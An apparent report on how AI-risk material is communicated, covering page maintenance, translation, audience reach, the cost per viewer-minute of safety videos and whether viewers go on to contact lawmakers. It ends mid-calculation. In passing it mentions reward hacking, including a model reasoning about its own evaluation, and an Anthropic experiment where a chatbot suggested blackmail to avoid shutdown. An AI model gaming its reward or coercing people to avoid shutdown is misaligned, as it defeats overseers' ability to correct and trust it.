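A page about AI risk usually mixes past events with predictions. In the reward hacking example, the boat race happened, while the danger from a system with a real job is a prediction. The simplest way to be honest is to word each claim to match how certain it is, using "did" for the boat race and "could" for the danger. A warning at the bottom of the page that the future is uncertain is much less useful, because it casts as much doubt on the boat race as on the prediction.

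AISafety.info conveys uncertainty and disagreement among experts only in part. In March 2026, its front page carefully warned that smarter-than-human AI "may" come soon and "could" lead to extinction. But one of the four arguments below that warning was titled "Experts are highly concerned", although some experts are not. The site's 16-minute introduction is better because it explains that experts disagree about whether people will lose control of AI.

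Uncertainty is especially hard to convey in a scenario because a story follows one sequence of events. Readers of AI 2027 will remember the year in its title better than any range of dates in the supporting research. Critics called its timelines too short, and Lightcone agrees. An alternate branch helps a little by showing that events could go differently.

Counterarguments left people less worried in the AI Impacts poll, so a writer who wants to alarm readers has a motive to leave them out. But readers will hear the counterarguments elsewhere and wonder why the website didn't mention them. A commenter on AISafety.info's introductions pointed out that an article that answers every objection is too long to finish, while one that skips a reader's favourite objection won't persuade that reader. The commenter suggested putting the answers in sections that stay folded until clicked, so that everyone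 can see an answer exists but only those who need it have to read it.

The beginners' thread has examples of real objections. One person argued that gaining power takes time and adds uncertainty, so an AI system might do better to get on with its task. A stock answer about why nobody could switch the system off would not address this argument. Another person had read one article and concluded that everyone would die, then read a second and felt fine, and wanted to know where the two sides begin to disagree, and why. A page explaining that is harder to write than a list of rebuttals, but probably more useful.

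### Keeping pages correct

A page that was accurate when written can become wrong as AI changes. In 2016 it was reasonable to explain reward hacking as something a system stumbles upon, but by 2026 that explanation was incomplete. AISafety.info's page illustrates reward hacking with the boat race and an imagined cleaning robot, and neither example would prepare a reader for a model that reasons about its own evaluation. AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety?* similarly warns that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has little on modern deep learning.

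Readers should be able to see when someone last checked a page, not only when it was published. Copies on other sites can go out of date. AISafety.info posts some of its articles on forums with a note that the most up-to-date version is on its own site. Quietly changing a forecast date that turned out wrong would hide the mistake, so it is better to leave the original unchanged and publish a dated revision or a new edition. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, for example, mentions a sequel to AI 2027.

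Checking pages regularly is fairly cheap. An editor who spent 20 minutes on each of 300 pages twice a year would work 200 hours, or about five weeks full-time. At the rate AISafety.info paid its fellows, that would cost roughly $3,000, a quarter of what the project normally spends in a month. Technical pages and pages with errors will take longer. Volunteers who enjoy writing new answers may not enjoy rereading old ones, so checking is probably the first job to pay for.

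Inviting the public to contribute now takes more moderation work. New posts on LessWrong, the discussion forum that Lightcone runs, more than tripled in 2025, and many of them broke its rules on AI-generated text. Lightcone had to rebuild its moderation tools to cope. People who run a site that anyone can edit should expect some of the same problems, including plausible corrections that are wrong.

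### Translation

Translating a 300-page site into five more languages adds 1,500 pages to keep correct, and the editors may be unable to read any of them. AISafety.info hoped to translate the best articles on AI safety, but only if its funding appeal succeeded. A small team would do better to translate one short introduction, choose examples that won't become outdated, and ask a native speaker who knows the subject to check the translation. The term "reward hacking" needs particular care because a literal translation may suggest a computer crime.

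Some people have used the Stampy chatbot in Spanish and Chinese and seem to have been satisfied. Having it answer in other languages is much cheaper than translating pages, but nobody checks its answers before the reader sees them. AI 2027 spread to other languages through news stories in more than a dozen of them, so journalists did the translating and chose which parts to leave out.

### How readers arrive

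AISafety.info planned to rely on a creator for most of its audience. The team delayed the full launch until the answers were good enough, and then wanted Miles to send his YouTube viewers to the site. It also planned to let other organisations put its search box on their pages. Reaching other people's audiences makes sense for a project that can't afford advertising. Both approaches also bring in people who have just heard something about AI and have a question, and linked answers suit them well.

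Links and newsletters bring in readers more slowly. Epoch AI reported 987,000 active users in 2025, 6,700 sites that linked to it, and 10,300 newsletter subscribers. Subscribers equalled about 1% of users, but Epoch can reach them again without relying on a search engine. Most people who heard of AI 2027 probably never visited its site. Lightcone estimates that around 100 million people read or watched something about the scenario, including two very popular videos. That is about 11 people for every view of the site.

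Search engines can now show an AI-written summary above their links, and chatbots can answer a question without showing any links. Either may satisfy someone who only wants to know what reward hacking is, so a site made of short definitions is especially likely to lose readers. A long scenario or an original dataset should lose fewer, because a summary doesn't include the full scenario or the data.

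Two sites in the field nevertheless grew in 2025. Epoch had 4.3 times as many active users as in 2024. LessWrong had almost twice as many users and about 65% more visits, and Lightcone reports that language models were sending the site hundreds to thousands of people a day. These totals don't show how many people read only a summary, and growing interest in AI could have hidden a large loss of readers. Both sites also publish original work that a chatbot might cite, while an introduction for beginners mostly repeats what a chatbot can already explain.

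Visits are becoming a worse measure of whether an explanation reaches people, because a reader may see one sentence from a page in a chatbot's answer, without the paragraph around it. Writers can prepare for this by putting each claim's caveats and date in the same sentence as the claim. Unlike "AI systems cheat," the sentence "In 2016, a system trained by OpenAI learned to collect points instead of finishing a race" is still accurate on its own.

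## Which formats reach people, and at what cost?

A very successful YouTube video can cost about 11 cents for each hour a person spends watching, while Super Bowl advertising costs about $8 per hour watched. Most websites and books have no comparable figure. The figures for video can change tenfold when someone corrects the data or scores the same audience differently.

### Putting a price on a minute of viewing

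Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to do for AI safety videos what the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health, and compare what different projects achieve per dollar. Austin works at Manifund, a platform that helps fund such videos, so the two had a stake in the answer. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM):

QAVM = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

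The first three terms give viewer-minutes, where one viewer-minute is one minute of a video watched by one person. For creators who didn't supply their own data, Abramovitch and Austin assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video. The other three terms are scores that a judge chooses:

- Qa is the value of the audience. It is 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world, usually falls between 1 and 10, and could reach a billion if the only viewer were the American president.
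- Qf is how well the video gets an important message across, compared with an average video by Rob Miles. If one minute of Miles is worth two minutes of the video in question, Qf is 0.5.
- Qm is how far the message agrees with the judge's aims, from 1 for the message the judge most wants to spread to −1 for its exact opposite.

Suppose a 15-minute video costs $5,000 and gets 100,000 views, and people watch a third of it on average. That is 500,000 viewer-minutes. Multiplying by scores of 4, 0.5 and 0.75 gives 750,000 QAVM, or 150 per dollar. A judge who scored the audience 6 instead of 4 and fidelity 1 instead of 0.5 would get 450 per dollar.

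Abramovitch and Austin count a creator's time as a cost even if nobody paid for it, since the creator could have earned money elsewhere. They then subtract any advertising and sponsorship income. They find that good AI safety channels produced about 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar.

For comparison, they considered a 30-second advertisement during the 2025 Super Bowl, which would have cost about $8 million and reached 120 million Americans:

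120,000,000 × 0.5 minutes / $8,000,000 = 7.5 viewer-minutes per dollar

They round this to 8 and give the mostly American audience a score of 3, which makes 24 QAVM per dollar (22.5 without the rounding). Promoting an existing YouTube video costs about 3 cents for 15 seconds of viewing, which also comes to about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. Paying people the average global income of around $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 viewer-minutes per dollar.

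By these figures, a good channel is 7 to 13 times as cost-effective as the Super Bowl. The figures overstate the advertisement's cost-effectiveness because they leave out the cost of making it and don't account for how little anyone can explain in 30 seconds. They also overstate YouTube's, because the 150 to 300 comes from channels that have already found an audience, whereas an advertiser knows before paying roughly how many people will watch. One commenter pointed out that an estimate for YouTube as a whole would have to include the channels that failed. Abramovitch and Austin also measured what past spending achieved per dollar on average, and additional spending may achieve less.

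### Corrections and judged scores

Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips of interviews about AI on TikTok, disputed the ranking within a day. He said Abramovitch and Austin had undercounted his viewer-minutes about tenfold and put his costs at $24,000 instead of $8,000. His corrections raised the clips from 18 QAVM per dollar to 389, above the range for good channels. Abramovitch replied that the cost should be $26,000, because Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks and was asking for $2,000 a week, although his grant had covered only four of those weeks.

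In *All of Michaël Trazzi's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his forum posts, Trazzi later accepts the $26,000 and gives 4.15 million minutes for the whole period, or 160 minutes per dollar. He labels both the 160 and the original 18 as plain viewer-minutes, so the 389 was probably unadjusted too.

Once the two sides agree on the data, the result depends on the scores. Abramovitch and Austin had given the clips a combined score of 0.1, and Trazzi gave them 1. The same clips are therefore worth 16 QAVM per dollar to one judge and 160 to the other. (Trazzi had first proposed a score of 2, then halved it when he realised that he had been more generous about fidelity than Abramovitch was with other channels.)

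Abramovitch and Austin estimated that Miles's work had cost $1 million over ten years and produced 31.6 million viewer-minutes. Miles put his grants at about $300,000 and his channel's viewing at 46.4 million minutes, plus roughly 97 million for his appearances on Computerphile, a computer-science channel. He calculated that they had underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8.

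That figure is probably too high, because the $1 million was meant to include the value of his unpaid time. Even if it is right, the extra viewing raises his average from about 32 to 144 viewer-minutes per dollar, though counting what Computerphile spent on filming and editing would lower the 144.

Abramovitch and Austin scored Miles's audience at 12 and the audience of Rational Animations, an animated explainer channel, at 4. They gave Miles the higher score because Abramovitch had asked roughly 50 people which AI safety creators they watched, and all of them named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of him. According to Trazzi, only four of the 50 worked in the field, and the rest were regulars at local social events. A high score for inspiring careers also makes little sense for a campaign that wants ordinary voters to care about AI. Such a campaign might do better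 to score every voter in the same district equally.

Subtracting income from costs can also make a podcast look more cost-effective even if its audience doesn't grow. Abramovitch and Austin put the cost of Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast, at $750,000 over two years and its income at $500,000, which leaves $250,000. If sponsors had paid $700,000, the remaining cost would have been $50,000, and the podcast would have looked five times as cost-effective with the same audience. Abramovitch admits that a podcast that makes money "somewhat breaks" the formulas.

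Michael Dickens, another commenter, ranked the channels without any judged scores. He calculated views per dollar, then combined this with viewer-minutes per dollar by taking a geometric mean (the square root of one multiplied by the other). He used the original data, before most of the corrections:

| Channel | Views per dollar | Rank on views and minutes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 5 |
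| AI in Context | 36 | 1 |
| AI Species | 35 | 2 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 3 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 4 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 6 |
| Rob Miles | 7 | 8 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi's longer videos) | 7 | 7 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 9 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 10 |

Rational Animations ranks near the bottom despite its large audience because it has spent $4.4 million. The Future of Life Institute's podcast ranks near the top only because it was credited with all 17 million views of the institute's YouTube channel, which includes popular short films about killer robots and nuclear war. Trazzi counted only about a million views for the podcast itself, which would cut its 35 views per dollar to about 2. AI in Context and AI Species are the only channels that do well on every measure and have no obvious error in their data. The host of Doom Debates replied that a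 young channel should get credit for the audience it may have later. Abramovitch and Austin had left out future growth because every creator would predict plenty of it.

### Is the hundredth minute worth as much as the first?

QAVM treats one person who watches for 100 minutes the same as 100 people who watch for one minute each. Dickens objected that the hundredth minute probably matters far less to a viewer than the first. Suppose the second minute is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. Then one person watching for 100 minutes is worth about as much as 5 people watching for one minute each, rather than 100.

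Jeff Kaufman, who made a similar objection, would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long video, although the longer video produces more viewer-minutes. Abramovitch wasn't sure about that choice, but said he would prefer the hour-long video if 5 or 6 million people watched it. That makes one hour-long viewing worth 17 to 20 two-minute viewings, whereas counting only minutes would make it worth 30. Abramovitch considers this close enough to keep the formula simple, but it means that QAVM overrates a minute of long video by half or more, compared with a minute of short video.

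Abramovitch also asked his critics when they had last taken action because of a video under a minute long, compared with a ten-minute video, a 100-minute podcast or a book that takes 1,000 minutes to read. He is probably right that the book has the most effect on each person. But counting minutes equally is justified only if the book has a thousand times the effect of the one-minute clip. Some of the book's readers would also have acted without it, since people who finish a book about AI risk were usually already interested.

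Drew Spartz, who runs AI Species, suggested using advertisers' prices as evidence of how much a view is worth. He earned about $7 per thousand views on a 40-minute video and $4 on a ten-minute one, while short clips generally earn 10 to 100 times less per view than long videos. These prices suggest that a view of a longer video is worth more, but not in proportion to its length, since the 40-minute video earned less than twice as much per view as one a quarter as long. However, advertisers pay to reach people who buy things, who may not be the people most open to an argument about regulation.

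Nobody can settle the dispute with the existing data, because view counts don't show how many different people watched. Many people who watch one AI safety channel probably watch the others too. A campaign that wants more people to hear about a risk should therefore consider views per dollar as well as minutes watched per dollar, and prefer creators whose followers don't already watch videos about AI.

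### AI in Context

80,000 Hours, the careers-advice nonprofit, decided to start a video programme in mid-2024, as people turned from written content to video. 80,000 Hours (2025) reports that the first long video on its new channel, AI in Context, had nearly two million views in a week. It retells the AI 2027 scenario in 34 minutes. The second is about the day in 2025 when Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, began calling itself MechaHitler. Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos*, gives the results up to December:

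| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | 197,000 | 50,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | $160,000 | $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The second video's totals actually work out to $0.42 an hour. The average view of each video lasted a little over nine minutes.

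Abramovitch and Austin had earlier estimated that the first video cost $126,000. Both estimates include about $50,000 of direct spending, but Abramovitch and Austin valued staff time at about $75,000, while Messinger valued it at about $110,000 for 450 hours of work. If the earlier estimate used the same hours, it valued staff time at about $167 an hour, compared with Messinger's $244. Using the lower rate would reduce the cost per hour of viewing only from 11 cents to 9.

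Luck has a much larger effect on cost. Messinger's team had expected the first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. At nine minutes a view, the video would then have cost between $20 and $70 per hour watched. The second video cost slightly more than the first and got less than a third of the views. A funder considering a similar video should expect a result much closer to the second video's than the first's, and perhaps far worse than either.

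Messinger suggests that an hour of video is worth between a third and one three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website, because viewers are less likely to be the people the organisation wants and probably concentrate less, though more of them would never have found the organisation otherwise. At one three-hundredth, the equivalent of an hour's reading would cost about $34 for the first video and $125 for the second.

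Messinger thinks even that cost is low for the programmes that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile. A commenter on an update from 80,000 Hours (2025) calculated that the whole organisation spent about $18 per hour of engagement in 2024. But that average combines hours on the website with hours in programmes such as one-to-one career advice, which can cost much more per hour and may be worth it.

Messinger attributes the success of the first AI in Context video mainly to its topic, story, presenter and cinematic look. The topic probably mattered a lot, since a BBC World Service video about AI 2027 was also an unusual hit, and another YouTuber's video on it did about eight times as well as her average. The AI in Context video also had help that most creators can't get, because 80,000 Hours announced it in a newsletter with 500,000 subscribers.

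On average, people watched a larger share of the second video than of the first, and more of those who saw its thumbnail clicked on it. But the second video spread less, apparently because fewer people shared it. The first video got 4% of its traffic from outside YouTube, compared with 1.1% for the second. A public recommendation from Hank Green made no visible difference to the second video's views, though many new subscribers said they had come because of him.

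The team kept testing new titles and thumbnails after each launch, which Messinger calls crucial. Spartz had a similar experience, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. His video about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down, flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

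Each AI in Context video took nine to eleven weeks to make, and scriptwriting was the main limit on how many the team could produce. The video team has since grown, but in early 2026 it still had only four of 80,000 Hours' 50 staff, according to the organisation's *Half-year update* (2026). By then the first two videos had passed 10 million and 3 million views.

In early 2026 the channel released a third video, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. 80,000 Hours says the team had been talking around its central message and wanted to set out one complete argument for existential risk. The video includes interviews with Soares, a sitting congressman and a former Trump adviser on AI, and gives viewers clearer advice on what to do next. One forum commenter loved the production but thought it might be too technical for a general audience, and another couldn't follow why the AI in the story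 did what it did. The announcement came out with the video, so it gives no audience figure.

### How the other formats compare

William Kiely, a commenter on Abramovitch and Austin's post, roughly estimated that *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute fictional film about superintelligence, produced 228 viewer-minutes per dollar. Kiely assumed that its 507,000 viewers watched a third of it on average and that a $20,000 prize covered the director's costs, but didn't know whether the prize had been enough.

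The Existential Risk Observatory, which promotes articles about AI risk in newspapers and magazines, claims 254 minutes of reading per dollar. It assumes that people spend 57 seconds on a short article and 123 seconds on a long one. It estimates the number of readers mostly from circulation, and its founder accepts that this estimate may be too high. If only one in ten of the people counted as readers opened the article, the figure would be about 25 minutes per dollar.

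| Format | Time per person | Viewer-minutes per dollar | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long video (AI in Context's first) | 9 minutes | 525 | An exceptional hit |
| Long video (AI in Context's second) | 9 minutes | 144 | Still far above the audience the team had expected |
| Press articles (Existential Risk Observatory) | 1 to 2 minutes | 254 | Counts people who may not have opened the article |
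| Short film (*Writing Doom*) | 9 minutes, assumed | 228 | Nobody has confirmed the cost |
| Short clips (Trazzi) | Up to 4 minutes | 160 | People may be scrolling without paying attention |
| Promoted YouTube video | 15 seconds | 8 | Leaves out the cost of making the video |
| Super Bowl advertisement | 30 seconds | 7.5 | Leaves out the cost of making the advertisement |

Podcasts are hard to place in this table. People watch Trazzi's most popular episodes for 12% of their length, compared with about 40% for a good 12-minute video, so the 33% that Abramovitch and Austin assumed is probably too high for podcasts. But 12% of a two-hour interview is 14 minutes, longer than the average viewer spends on AI in Context. YouTube's figures also leave out audio-only listeners, who the host of Cognitive Revolution believes are his more engaged audience.

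Books take the most time, and their readers usually pay for them. If a book takes 1,000 minutes to read, 10,000 people who finish it spend as much total time on it as a million people spend on an AI in Context video. But there is no good public estimate of how many people have finished any book about AI risk, or of how much it cost to reach them.

Most websites have no public figures for cost or audience. AISafety.info had about 15,000 visitors in a month of 2023 and later put its normal spending at $12,000 a month, which would be about 80 cents a visitor. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different years. The first AI in Context video cost far less, at under two cents a view, but a visitor to the website arrives with a question and may be worth much more than someone who watched a video because YouTube recommended it.

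Courses and workshops reach the fewest people, but their organizers can measure what participants learned. Martin Percy, who makes interactive videos, asked people at the start and end of a workshop how important the AI revolution was. The share who said it was as important as the evolution of humans rose from about 10% to 40%. Percy was evaluating his own workshop and had no comparison group. Still, asking viewers the same question at the beginning and end of a YouTube video could measure understanding on a far larger scale than in a classroom.

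### "The AI Doc"

In *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, the director Daniel Roher, an expectant father, asks critics of the AI companies and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind what kind of world his child will inherit. The trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April 2026, but far fewer people saw the film in cinemas. According to The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026), the film opened in 786 American cinemas on March 27 and took $646,020 in its first weekend. Takings fell by 62% in the second week, and the film took $1.27 million in total over its two-week run.

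The Numbers reports the film's box office takings but not how many tickets it sold. At an assumed $12 a ticket, about 106,000 people saw it. If they all stayed for the full 104 minutes, they watched for a total of about 184,000 hours, roughly an eighth of the time people had spent on AI in Context's first video by December 2025. However, each filmgoer heard far more of the argument than the typical viewer of the video. The film's budget isn't public, so there is no way to calculate its cost per hour watched.

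Most of the film's audience will probably watch it at home. It reached the streaming service Peacock on May 15, as Antena 3's *Un documentar nou pe Netflix arată „care-i faza” cu AI-ul* (2026) reports, and Netflix on September 15. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) claims that hundreds of millions of people can now easily see it. The nonprofit's founders appear in the film, and the claim counts people with access to it, a very different number from those who have watched it. The film reached Netflix in the same month that the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so its effect on opinion would be difficult to separate from theirs.

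### Advertisements and sponsored videos

If advertising buys only about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar, the $8 million budget of the Future of Life Institute's "Protect What's Human" campaign would pay for about a million hours of viewing, less than the first AI in Context video got for $160,000. But unlike a YouTube creator, an advertiser can choose whom to reach. The institute could run its ads in states considering AI laws and show them to people who would never click on a video about AI. Those people may also be less attentive, and several commenters on Abramovitch and Austin's post would score an audience reached by advertising lower for that reason.

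80,000 Hours has spent less on digital advertisements and YouTube sponsorships since it analyzed their impact internally. Visits to its website fell in the second half of 2025, after it also scaled back the marketing that brought in newsletter subscribers. Even an established website may therefore have to keep paying to attract some of its readers. But 80,000 Hours mainly wants to reach people who might change careers, so advertising could still suit a campaign that needs support from a majority of voters.

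Sponsoring an established creator falls somewhere between making a video and buying an advertisement. ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views across all its videos in 2025 and the first months of 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, and the SciShow episode ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. ControlAI hasn't said what it paid for either.

Spartz estimates that a sponsor pays roughly $30,000 to $70,000 for a million views on a long video, or 3 to 7 cents a view. At that rate, the SciShow episode might have cost between $54,000 and $126,000, though sponsoring a whole episode could well cost more than an ordinary mention. The rate is higher than the cost per view of AI in Context's first video and about the same as that of its second, but the sponsor takes much less risk of reaching nobody.

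The sponsor gives up some control of the message. Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us, though he takes the opposite view seriously. That may make him more persuasive to viewers who trust him, provided they know who paid.

### Training new creators

In 2025 Mox, a San Francisco venue, planned a paid three-month fellowship to train 20 creators. Mox argued for the training by citing figures that each dollar spent on AI safety video bought about 120 viewer-minutes. Beginners are unlikely to match that average, which comes from established channels.

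The Frame Fellowship avoided part of this problem by choosing experienced creators. It had about a dozen fellows in early 2026, including former climate activists and a creator who had made videos about romance novels. One fellow, Janet Oganah, makes videos about AI and work for an audience that is about 70% women and includes many people from the African diaspora. She might reach fewer people than an established AI safety channel with the same money, but far more of them would be hearing about the subject for the first time. That benefit counts towards QAVM only if the judge includes it in the audience score.

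Many of the nearly 60 creators at Plz Don't Kill Us, the July boot camp in Berkeley, were beginners. They had to post a video by 11:59 pm each day or leave the house. If everyone had lasted the month, they would have made about 1,800 videos, few of which needed to mention AI. One fellow, Tyler Alterman, told Transformer that a star like Ariana Grande would alienate many of her fans if she suddenly took up AI safety.

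Neither programme appears to have published its total audience, and the views from July would be a poor measure of Plz Don't Kill Us. Its plan could succeed even if most of the 1,800 videos fail, as long as one or two of the creators become famous, still trust the organisers, and agree to talk about AI when asked. To find out whether that happened, a funder would have to follow all 60 creators for several years and compare them with similar creators who applied but didn't get a place.

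## Do readers and viewers act on what they learn?

A video that makes one easy request can get far more people to write to a lawmaker than a much more popular video that mostly explains the issue. But the evidence comes largely from campaigners' own counts, and most creators publish how many people watched but not what they did next.

### Two videos and one email tool

ControlAI has an online tool that helps people email their representatives about AI risk. On May 30, 2025, Siliconversations, a fairly small YouTube channel, released *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*. The whole video was devoted to getting viewers to use the tool, which takes 17 seconds. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 emails per 100 views.

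Rational Animations, an animated explainer channel, also made a video with ControlAI, and it got 1.4 million views. At Siliconversations' rate, the video would have led to 35,000 emails. It apparently led to far fewer than 2,000, or less than 0.14 per 100 views.

Both claims come from Trazzi, the TikTok creator who disputed the cost-effectiveness figures. His claim about Siliconversations is much better supported, because he gives round numbers and cites a source. For Rational Animations he gives no number of emails, only his impression after talking to people at ControlAI and at the channel. ControlAI could settle the matter by publishing how many emails followed each of its collaborations.

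Trazzi thinks Siliconversations did better because it relentlessly urged viewers to send emails, whereas other creators talk about AI risk in general and leave a link below the video. He may be right, but the two videos also had different audiences. People who click on a title about a trick to stop AI from killing them are probably more willing to act than people who came for an animation. A fair test would make two versions of the same video with different endings and show each to a random half of the viewers.

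Trazzi also proposed replacing the minutes in the QAVM formula with actions, so that a video's value would be its views, times the judged scores, times the successful calls to action per view. Since views times actions per view is the number of actions, the formula counts actions, such as emails, and adjusts for who took them and why. This is simple, but it gives a score of zero to any video that doesn't ask viewers to do anything.

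### Messages and people

ControlAI (2026) reports that more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain used its tools to contact their lawmakers between December 2024 and January 2026. They sent over 160,000 messages, or about five each.

One person can easily send several messages. An American has two senators and one representative in the House, so a single visit to such a tool can produce three emails. The Center for AI Safety's similar tool, *Reach Your Officials About AI*, also covers state representatives. The user picks the offices and the issues that matter most, and the tool finds the officials, drafts an email that the user can edit, and sends it. People can also write again when a new bill comes up.

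The number of people who write to lawmakers measures how many viewers a campaign moved to act, while the number of messages measures how much mail lawmakers received. Treating each message as a separate person can make a video look several times more persuasive than it was. If the people who wrote after the Siliconversations video also sent five emails each, the 2,000 emails came from only about 400 people, and one viewer in 200 acted rather than one in 40.

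A growing total is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people sent the messages. By June 2026, ControlAI reported a total of more than 195,000 on the page about its American work. The extra 35,000 messages could have come from 35,000 new people, or from the original 30,000 sending about one more each.

For comparison, lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, describes several British campaigns. Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask", which began in 2005 and demanded a climate law, got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs. It had a coalition of over 100 organisations behind it and a much more familiar subject, whereas ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff. (The post's two authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft.)

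The post also shows that few supporters write to lawmakers, even among those who have signed up for updates. About a quarter of the more than 200,000 people on ControlAI's mailing list are British, and they had sent a little over 10,000 emails by May 2026, so at most about one in five had written. According to the post, those emails persuaded roughly five to ten parliamentarians to sign ControlAI's statement, or about one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Most of the other signatures came from ControlAI's own meetings with lawmakers.

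### What makes a request work

In *Voice and Equality* (1995), a study of political participation in the United States, Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady concluded that people stay out of politics because they can't take part, don't want to, or weren't asked. An explanatory video mainly addresses the second reason, by giving people a motive. ControlAI's tool addresses the first by letting people write to their representative in seconds, even if they don't know the representative's name. But a video that explains the danger without asking viewers to act doesn't address the third reason, which is the easiest to fix.

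How many people act also depends on how much a campaign asks of them. In 2023 and 2024, Greenpeace volunteers in Britain knocked on 50,000 doors and collected 223,737 pledges from voters, but their campaign produced only 10,315 emails to candidates, about one for every 22 pledges. A pledge takes less effort than an email, and an email from a template takes less than a personal letter or a visit to a lawmaker's office. The easiest request will get the most responses, but it may not influence lawmakers the most. *Talking to Congress*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites two studies in which contact from constituents increased state legislators' support for what the constituents requested.

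People are also more likely to follow through when they have planned when and how they will act. Before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary, David Nickerson and Todd Rogers tested different phone calls to voters. Some callers asked people what time they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Those calls raised turnout by about four percentage points among the people they reached, while ordinary encouragement had no clear effect. The gain came from households with only one eligible voter, perhaps because couples and families already make plans together. A video's presenter can't talk through a plan with each viewer, but can ask viewers to pause and send the email immediately, which removes the need for a plan.

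Many AI safety videos make no specific request of viewers, or make several at once. AI in Context's video about AI 2027 ended with a section on what to do and pointed viewers to a list of links, including career advice, courses and ControlAI. Messinger later wrote that the team wanted viewers to do something but wasn't sure what. A long list helps a viewer who is already determined to get involved, but someone with two minutes to spare may close the page without choosing.

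Some of the uncertainty comes from the campaigners' aims. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, some of the groups recruiting creators want an immediate halt to work on superintelligent AI, while others want people to realise that time to act may be running out. The first aim suggests an obvious action for viewers, such as asking a lawmaker to support a ban, but viewers can fulfil the second without doing anything.

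Length and trust probably help too, since viewers who have come to trust someone over an hour may not need a 17-second trick to get them to act. Spartz, who runs AI Species, decided against making short clips because he thinks their creators can rarely get viewers to buy a product or join an online group, let alone a protest. He has reason to favor long videos because he makes them, but Trazzi, who posts short clips, also says that a long interview with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy led many people to sign up for PauseAI.

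### Material that asks for nothing

Trazzi thinks it would be short-sighted to judge every video by the emails it produces, because some videos are the first step in a career change that takes years. He says he learned about AI 2027 from a podcast interview with two of its authors, then read the scenario and watched two videos about it, and each source made the story more concrete. If the second video had ended with a request and he had acted on it, a count of actions would have credited that video and none of the three earlier sources.

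Material that doesn't ask people to act can also reach audiences that a campaign can't. A teacher may show a class a video that explains reward hacking but refuse to show one that ends with a call to lobby for a ban. Viewers who dislike being recruited may also watch for longer if they aren't asked to do anything, though nobody seems to have tested this with AI safety videos.

The video's value depends heavily on what viewers later do. As an invented example, suppose one in every 100,000 views of the Rational Animations video eventually leads someone to switch to a career in AI safety. Its 1.4 million views would then add 14 people to the field, and many funders would value them more than 2,000 emails from a template. If the rate is one in ten million, the video will probably add nobody. Both rates seem possible, and we can't tell from the view count which is closer to the truth.

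Votes are even harder to trace to something a person read or watched. Ballots are secret, and each vote reflects many issues, so even a voter who saw a video two years earlier may not know whether it made a difference. The case for patient education is therefore almost impossible to disprove, which should worry anyone who funds it. It is also a weak case for a campaign that wants a law passed this year.

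Organisations can still collect some evidence. For example, Rob Miles made a video about careers in AI safety that links to 80,000 Hours' advice service. The service could ask applicants what first interested them in the subject and compare applications from before and after the video. A few hundred answers would give a funder better evidence of whether viewers act than another million views would, although applicants would forget some influences and overrate the ones they remember best, and some would have applied anyway.

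### Measuring each step

Without such data, even a successful video team can't tell how much good it is doing. Messinger said in December 2025 that the AI in Context team had not yet decided on a final measure of success. Percy, who makes interactive videos, partly blames YouTube for this, because it shows creators how long people watched but not whether they understood anything, changed their minds or acted. He suggested that Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, who devised the QAVM formula, should have called their analysis an estimate of cost per view.

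Suppose a campaign makes a ten-minute video arguing that outside experts should test powerful AI systems before release, and wants viewers to write to their representatives. The campaign can separately check each step from watching the video to writing to a representative.

A comprehension question shows whether viewers followed the argument. It should describe a new case, because people can repeat a phrase from the video without understanding it. If the question has four possible answers, a quarter of the people who don't know will guess correctly. So if 70% of viewers answer correctly, about 60% know the answer. The other 40% guess, and a quarter of them, or 10% of all viewers, guess correctly. If 40% of people who haven't seen the video answer correctly, about 20% know. The video has then taught the point to about 40% of viewers, although the raw scores differ by only 30 points.

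A randomised comparison shows whether the video changes opinions. The comparison group should watch a video of the same length about something else. If half of people already support compulsory testing and the campaign hopes to raise that to 55%, it can work out how many people it needs:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is support without the video and p₂ is support with it. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that a video with no effect would appear to have one only one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so a real rise of five points would show up four times in five. With these figures:

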